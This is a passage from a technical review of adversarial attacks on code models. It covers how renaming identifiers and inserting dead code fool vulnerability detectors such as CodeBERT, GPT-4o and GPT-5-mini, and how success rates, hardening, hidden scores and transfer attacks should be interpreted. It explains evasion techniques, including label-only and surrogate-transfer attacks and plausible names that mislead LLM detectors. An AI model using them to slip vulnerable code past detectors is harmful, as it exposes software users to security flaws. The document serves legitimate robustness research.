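One of the published rules is wrong as printed. It changes `switch (x) {case 1: foo();}` to `switch (x) {case 0:; case 1: foo();}`. The original calls `foo()` only when `x` is 1, but the new `case 0` has no `break`, so execution falls through and `foo()` also runs when `x` is 0.

Compiling the code wouldn't reveal this error. *NatGVD* (2025), which attacks vulnerability detectors that represent code as a graph, reports that all its rewritten Devign files compiled. Two of its authors also compared 100 of them with the originals by hand and found no change in behaviour, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 0% to 3.7% for the error rate. By contrast, Hort and colleagues found errors in more than half of the published rewrites they checked, but in their test a single faulty example was enough to fail a rewrite.

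The risk also differs between kinds of rewrite. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* uses only renaming and dead-code insertion because, unlike reordering statements, they don't require analysis of what the program does. The pattern is similar in Strike's automatic checks, which inspect the code without running it. They passed 99.58% of renamings, 98.72% of dead-code insertions and 97.91% of reorderings, but only 92.64% of changes to control structures. For most of the remaining control-structure changes, the checks were inconclusive, and Strike doesn't count those as successes.

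## Does a lower attack success rate mean a more robust model?

A lower attack success rate is evidence of a more robust model only for the task, data and attack that produced it. The ranking of two models can change with the task. One model can also have a lower rate than another because the attack has less information to work with, even though just as many rewrites of the code would fool either model.

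### Ranking models

In experiments by Yang and colleagues, ALERT succeeded more often against GraphCodeBERT than against CodeBERT in vulnerability detection (76.95% vs. 53.62%) and authorship attribution (61.47% vs. 35.78%), but less often in clone detection (7.96% vs. 27.79%). Robust accuracy ranks the two models the same way on each task, so neither model is more robust across all three tasks.

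The benchmark by Wen and colleagues suggests that the models' ranking depends much more on the task than on the search method. Within each of the four tasks, CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 rank in the same order under all eight search methods, including random search. CodeT5 is the easiest to attack in three of the tasks and the hardest in clone detection. The gaps between models vary more across search methods. In vulnerability detection, GraphCodeBERT's attack success rate is 3 points higher than CodeBERT's under greedy search and 35 points higher under genetic search.

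Apart from random search, those methods all chose from the same kind of names. Attacks that differ in more than their search can reverse the order of the models, as they do in Du and colleagues' results for vulnerability detection on the OWASP Benchmark:

| Attack | CodeBERT | CodeGPT | PLBART |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | 57.12% | 29.68% | 25.09% |
| ACCENT | 31.10% | 24.95% | 35.07% |
| StyleTransfer | 21.97% | 9.04% | 25.58% |
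| WIR-Random | 18.17% | 13.11% | 22.23% |
| ALERT | 4.23% | 4.75% | 17.28% |

CodeBERT looks the weakest of the three classifiers under MHM and PLBART the strongest, but their positions are reversed under ALERT. Accuracy can't explain this, since all three are between 97% and 100% accurate. Someone who chose CodeBERT because of its result under ALERT would have a detector that MHM fools on more than half of the programs.

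A real attacker could try all five attacks, so the more useful figure is the share of programs that at least one of them breaks. The published rates only place this share between 57% and 100% for CodeBERT, 35% and 100% for PLBART, and 30% and 82% for CodeGPT. These ranges overlap, so they don't show which model is the most robust against the five attacks together.

### The same type of model on different data

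ALERT's success rate against CodeBERT in vulnerability detection is 53.62% on Devign, 4.23% on OWASP and 0.14% on the Java version of Juliet. The last figure amounts to about four functions in a test set of 2,954.

One possible cause is how sure the classifiers were before the attack. With two labels, the true-label confidence p can be written as log-odds:

z = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The label flips when z, the log-odds of the correct label, falls below zero. A confidence of 0.55 corresponds to z = 0.2, and 0.99 to z = 4.6. Suppose the best renaming lowers z by 1 on every program. It then flips the label of every program that started with a confidence below 0.73, and no others. The Devign classifier is only 63.76% accurate, so many of its correct answers may have had low confidence, whereas the OWASP classifier is 98.70% accurate and may have had few such answers. Their attack success rates could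 then differ widely even if renaming lowered z by the same amount for both.

However, high accuracy doesn't guarantee a low attack success rate. MHM fooled the OWASP classifier on 57.12% of programs, even though the same classifier resisted ALERT so well. In Wen and colleagues' benchmark, CodeBERT classified contest solutions with 95.25% accuracy, but greedy search still succeeded on half of them. *SoK* (2025), which compares large language models with smaller fine-tuned models as vulnerability detectors, calls robustness "orthogonal to clean performance". The smaller models did better on unmodified code, but good results there did not predict which models would withstand the attacks.

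The datasets also differ in programming language and in the kind of programs they contain. A classifier trained on a test suite, such as OWASP or Juliet, may rely on method names or library calls, which ALERT can't rename. Nobody has separated these explanations, because the language, the programs and the trained classifier all changed together, and neither group published the classifiers' confidence scores before the attack. With those scores, researchers could check whether programs with similar initial confidence are equally easy to attack within each dataset.

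### Separately trained copies

Success rates can differ widely even for the same type of model on the same data. ALERT's success rate against CodeBERT on BigCloneBench was 27.79% in Yang and colleagues' study and 14.48% in Du and colleagues'. Accuracy doesn't explain the 13-point gap, since both classifiers were right on about 96% to 97% of the test pairs. Sampling error doesn't either, because it is at most about 1.4 points for each rate. The rates for CodeGPT on this dataset also differ, at 6.59% in Du and colleagues' study and 12.49% in Duan and colleagues'.

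Small choices in fine-tuning could affect the attack success rate. Yang and colleagues, for example, raised the maximum input length to 512 tokens. With a shorter limit, any renaming past the cutoff would not affect the classifier's output.

Comparing greedy search in two studies gives a better idea of how far such results agree. Yang et al. and Wen et al. both ran it on the same three datasets, with up to 30 candidate names per occurrence or variable.

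| Task | Model | Yang and colleagues | Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | CodeBERT | 49.42% | 54.58% |
| Vulnerability detection | GraphCodeBERT | 71.98% | 58.02% |
| Clone detection | CodeBERT | 23.20% | 23.67% |
| Clone detection | GraphCodeBERT | 6.75% | 17.50% |
| Authorship attribution | CodeBERT | 30.28% | 33.94% |
| Authorship attribution | GraphCodeBERT | 46.79% | 48.48% |

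In each task, the same model is easier to attack in both studies. The attack success rates for CodeBERT differ by at most about 5 points between the studies, but those for GraphCodeBERT differ by 14 points in vulnerability detection and 11 in clone detection. As a result, the gap between the models in vulnerability detection is 23 points in one study and 3 in the other.

The candidate names may be part of the reason, since only Yang and colleagues used GraphCodeBERT to generate the names for attacks on GraphCodeBERT. That would explain why the CodeBERT rates agree better. But the trained copies also differ, and in clone detection Wen and colleagues gave GraphCodeBERT one output while their other models had two.

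To measure the effect of training alone, researchers would have to fine-tune the same model several times with different random seeds and attack every copy with the same names. Both studies report results for only one copy per model and task, so it is unclear whether a gap of, say, ten points between two models would remain if someone retrained both.

### Models hardened against an attack

The usual way to make a classifier more robust is to train it further on adversarial examples, which produces a hardened model. Yang and colleagues ran the ALERT attack on the training data and added at most one rewritten version of each program to it. If the attack succeeded, they added the first adversarial example it found. Otherwise, they added the version that most lowered the model's confidence in the true label. They then fine-tuned the victim model on the original and rewritten programs.

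The hardened classifiers were tested on adversarial examples from earlier attacks on the original models. The CodeBERT classifiers labelled 87.59% of ALERT's examples correctly, and the GraphCodeBERT classifiers labelled 92.32% correctly. The original models score 0% on the same examples.

The 0% starting point makes the improvement look larger than it is, because the set contains only programs that fooled the original model. A different model would get many of them right without any hardening. When Wen and colleagues tested one model on adversarial examples made against another, only about 30% of those made by ALERT fooled it, which suggests that it got the other 70% right. A retrained copy of the same model would probably share more of the original's mistakes, so 70% may be too high a baseline. The fair comparison is with a copy given the same amount of extra training on ordinary programs,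 which Yang and colleagues don't report.

Hardening also worked less well against examples from another attack. On the stored examples that MHM made using ALERT's names, accuracy was 67.89% for CodeBERT and 75.93% for GraphCodeBERT. In clone detection, the hardened GraphCodeBERT classifier got fewer than half of these examples right.

### Attacking the hardened model again

Wen and colleagues split the test data into halves. They used successful attacks on one half to harden their models through extra training, then tested the hardened models on the other half in two ways. They replayed adversarial examples made against the original models, and they ran the attacks again from the start against the hardened models.

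The two tests give very different results, which explains an apparent contradiction in the paper. Hardened models have an average attack success rate of 37.09% in the text, but only 20% to 27% in the corresponding figure. The figure's bars match the results for stored examples, while 37.09% is the average for fresh attacks. The table shows both sets of results for the seven attacks with token-based names, averaged over three models and four tasks.

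| Attack | Original models | Hardened, stored examples | Hardened, fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 46.3% | 22.8% | 39.0% |
| Beam, width 2 | 47.3% | 22.6% | 38.9% |
| Genetic | 50.6% | 22.9% | 42.9% |
| MHM | 37.8% | 23.4% | 27.9% |
| ALERT | 49.0% | 21.6% | 38.9% |
| CodeAttack | 46.6% | 21.6% | 37.1% |
| RNNS | 46.6% | 24.4% | 35.0% |
| Average | 46.3% | 22.8% | 37.1% |

Hardening cut the success rate by half when measured on stored examples, but only by a fifth when measured with fresh attacks. With code-based names, the rate fell by 26.9 points on stored examples and 9.5 points under fresh attacks. The paper's headline improvement of 26.94% is the stored-example figure.

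In vulnerability detection, hardening appears to help on one test but not the other. After hardening against greedy search with token-based names, the stored examples succeeded 12 percentage points less often, but the fresh attack succeeded on 62.43% of programs, slightly more than before.

Even the fresh results may overstate the hardened models' robustness. Accuracy on unmodified programs rose by about 16 points in vulnerability detection. In authorship attribution, it rose by exactly 22.22 points for all but one of the attacks and sets of names, which would bring the three models to roughly 100%. Extra training on half of a small test set seems unlikely to raise accuracy that much. Some evaluation programs may also have been in the training data, in which case the models would probably be less robust on programs they had never seen. The higher accuracy also changes which programs are eligible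 for attack, so the success rates before and after hardening don't cover quite the same programs.

### Why a fresh attack is the stronger test

The two-variable program from the earlier sections shows how a hardened model can classify a stored adversarial example correctly but still be fooled by a new attack. Genetic search fooled the original classifier by renaming `a` to `y` and `b` to `p`, which lowered its confidence in the correct label to 0.45. Suppose that hardening raises the confidence for this pair to 0.70, lowers it for `x` and `q` from 0.58 to 0.48, and leaves the other scores unchanged. The hardened model now labels the stored example correctly, but a new greedy attack would choose `x` for `a`, try `q` for `b`, and succeed.

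A stored example tests the hardened model at one point in the search space, chosen because it exposed a weakness in a different model. A fresh attack can search for the hardened model's current weaknesses. If the fresh search were exhaustive, it would find every stored example that still works, so its success rate on the same programs couldn't be lower than the stored examples' rate. Greedy and genetic searches aren't exhaustive and might miss some of those examples. The safest count therefore includes every program on which either the stored example or the fresh attack succeeds.

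*Vulnerable Code Search* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in code search. A code search engine compares the embedding of a query with those of many programs and returns the most similar programs. The attack renames identifiers to make an irrelevant program look similar to the query. Against the original CodeT5+ model, it raised the similarity score by an average of 39.90 points on a 100-point scale. After the model was fine-tuned on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial data, stored adversarial examples raised the score by 4.00 points, but a fresh attack on the fine-tuned model raised it by 34.70.

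Fine-tuning only for robustness protected the model better against the fresh attack, which then gained just 7.14 points. But it cut the share of queries with the right program among the first five results from 88.0% to 42.6%, whereas the mixed fine-tuning kept it at 89.4%. The fresh attack used the model's gradients, so it had more information than the black-box attacks on classifiers.

Stored examples are still useful for checking that a known failure hasn't come back, because each needs only one query. They remain a common test of robustness, and Duan and colleagues also evaluated their hardened models on fixed sets of stored rewrites.

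### Hiding the confidence scores

A fresh attack can fail for a reason unrelated to robustness. Whether a rewrite is an adversarial example depends on the label the classifier gives it, not on the confidence scores. If a classifier's owner hides, rounds or rescales the scores without changing any prediction, the same adversarial examples still exist. But ALERT and similar attacks may succeed less often, because they use the scores to choose which rewrite to try next.

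Rounding alone can hide an attack's progress when a classifier is very confident. Suppose the log-odds for the correct label are 9 and a renaming lowers them to 6, which is a third of the way to a wrong prediction. The confidence goes from 0.9999 to 0.9975. If the classifier reports two decimal places, both scores are 1.00, and the attack has no basis for keeping the renaming.

With constant scores, greedy and genetic search lose their guidance, just as they do when the classifier returns only a label. MHM accepts every change, because its ratio is always 1, and becomes an ordinary random walk. (If the reported confidence is exactly 1, the ratio is 0/0 and the method needs a special rule.)

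All three attacks can still succeed by luck, since they check the label of every program they submit. A lower success rate under these conditions shows only that the search has become harder. Success rates can be used to compare two models' robustness only if the attack gets equally informative scores from both.

An attack that uses only the predicted label avoids the problem. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, argue that such attacks are harder to stop with simple defences than attacks guided by scores or gradients. Their image attack starts with a heavily altered picture that the classifier gets wrong, then moves step by step towards the original, keeping only versions that the classifier still gets wrong.

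A similar attack on code could rename everything and then restore the old names one at a time. This would help an attacker who is allowed only a few edits. Without that limit, the heavily renamed program would already count as a success, so the hard part would be finding it.

*A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (2024) cites thirteen black-box attacks that use confidence scores and only one, DIP, that uses just the predicted label. DIP uses a surrogate model, to which the attacker has full access, to estimate which places in the program matter most. It then inserts dead code there until the victim model's label changes. SVulAttack, described earlier, is a newer label-only attack.

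### Large language models as classifiers

These problems matter more when the classifier is a general-purpose language model such as ChatGPT. A user who asks whether a function is vulnerable may get only a one-word answer, without a score. The answer can also change between runs if the model samples its words at random.

If a model's answers vary randomly, an attack can succeed even when its rewrites have no effect. Suppose a model calls a vulnerable function "safe" 1% of the time, and renaming doesn't change that rate. An attack that submits 300 rewrites still has a 95% chance of getting at least one "safe" (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). To rule this out, a tester can submit the apparently successful rewrite and the original program again, perhaps 20 times each, and compare how often each gets the wrong label. These repeats have to be new queries, because the attack selected the rewrite for its wrong first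 answer.

Running thousands of queries per program on a commercial model is also expensive. A common alternative is a transfer attack, which finds adversarial examples against a surrogate and then submits them to the real target. If s is the success rate on the surrogate and t is the share of those successes that also fool the target, the attack succeeds on a share

s × t

of the surrogate's eligible programs. Both factors matter. In Wen and colleagues' transfers between CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5, MHM had the highest t of all the attacks, at 33%. But it had fewer successes to transfer, so it reached only 13% of the eligible programs, about the same as the others.

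Wen and colleagues also made an early attempt to transfer attacks to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). They took ten adversarial examples from the authorship task for each attack and source model, and asked ChatGPT whether two pieces of code had the same author. Genetic search with code-based names did best, fooling ChatGPT 42% of the time on average across the three source models. The highest single figure was 49%.

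This result is weak evidence about ChatGPT's robustness. With only thirty examples, the 95% Wilson interval around the 42% runs from roughly 26% to 60%. ChatGPT's task also differed from that of the source models, which was to pick the author from a list of 66. Without an error rate for unmodified pairs, it is impossible to tell how many wrong answers the renaming caused.

Newer models also make more mistakes on transferred examples. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Pro to pick the candidate that matched a description of a function. They replaced two of the wrong candidates with versions whose identifiers they had optimised on the small CodeT5+ model. Averaged over five programming languages, accuracy fell from 94.6% to 77.0% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 95.0% to 78.0% for Gemini-3.1-Pro.

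This worked only when the names looked plausible. When the attack ignored naming conventions, accuracy stayed above 90% for both models. Du and colleagues found the opposite for smaller classifiers, against which random names were the most effective. An attack that makes CodeBERT look fragile could therefore make a large language model look robust simply because the attack's names are too strange. The task is retrieval, though, so the result may not apply to vulnerability detection.

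In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) ran the closest test for vulnerability detection. They prepared five kinds of rewrite using a smaller open model and applied them unchanged to six detectors, without using the detectors' scores. The benchmark contains 5,000 vulnerable functions. An attack succeeded only if the detector recognised the vulnerability before the rewrite and clearly answered "benign" after it, so refusals and unreadable answers counted as failed attacks. The last column of the table shows the share of all 5,000 functions that each detector still recognised as vulnerable under all five kinds of rewrite.

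| Detector | Recognised before | At least one rewrite succeeded | Recognised under all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 31.04% | 99.68% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22.42% | 99.38% | 0.1% |
| CodeAstra | 69.08% | 95.00% | 3.5% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 99.04% | 87.72% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 46.00% | 87.00% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.62% | 44.04% | 41.2% |

GPT-4o has a slightly lower attack success rate than StarCoder2-15B, but StarCoder2-15B recognises twice as many vulnerabilities under attack. StarCoder2-15B isn't necessarily the better detector, though, because every function in the benchmark is vulnerable. Its recognition rate of 99.04% may partly reflect a tendency to answer "vulnerable" regardless of the code, which could only be measured by counting its false alarms on safe code.

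The second column also isn't comparable with the success rate of a single attack, because it counts a function as a success if any of five rewrites worked. Some successes may also be invalid, because in a check on functions that could be compiled, about 9% of the renamed versions no longer compiled.

The attack success rate against GPT-5-mini is unusually low, at 44.04%, and Sun and colleagues suggest that the model is generally more robust to this kind of change. But it may instead differ more from the model used to prepare the rewrites, so that fewer of them transferred. Attacking a detector directly would help distinguish between these explanations. Sun and colleagues did this for three of the open models, and the success rate rose by 0.2 to 4.9 points, but these models were already so easy to fool that the rate could not rise much. They report only the transfer attack for GPT-5-mini,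 so a direct attack could still show that it is much less robust than the 44.04% rate suggests.
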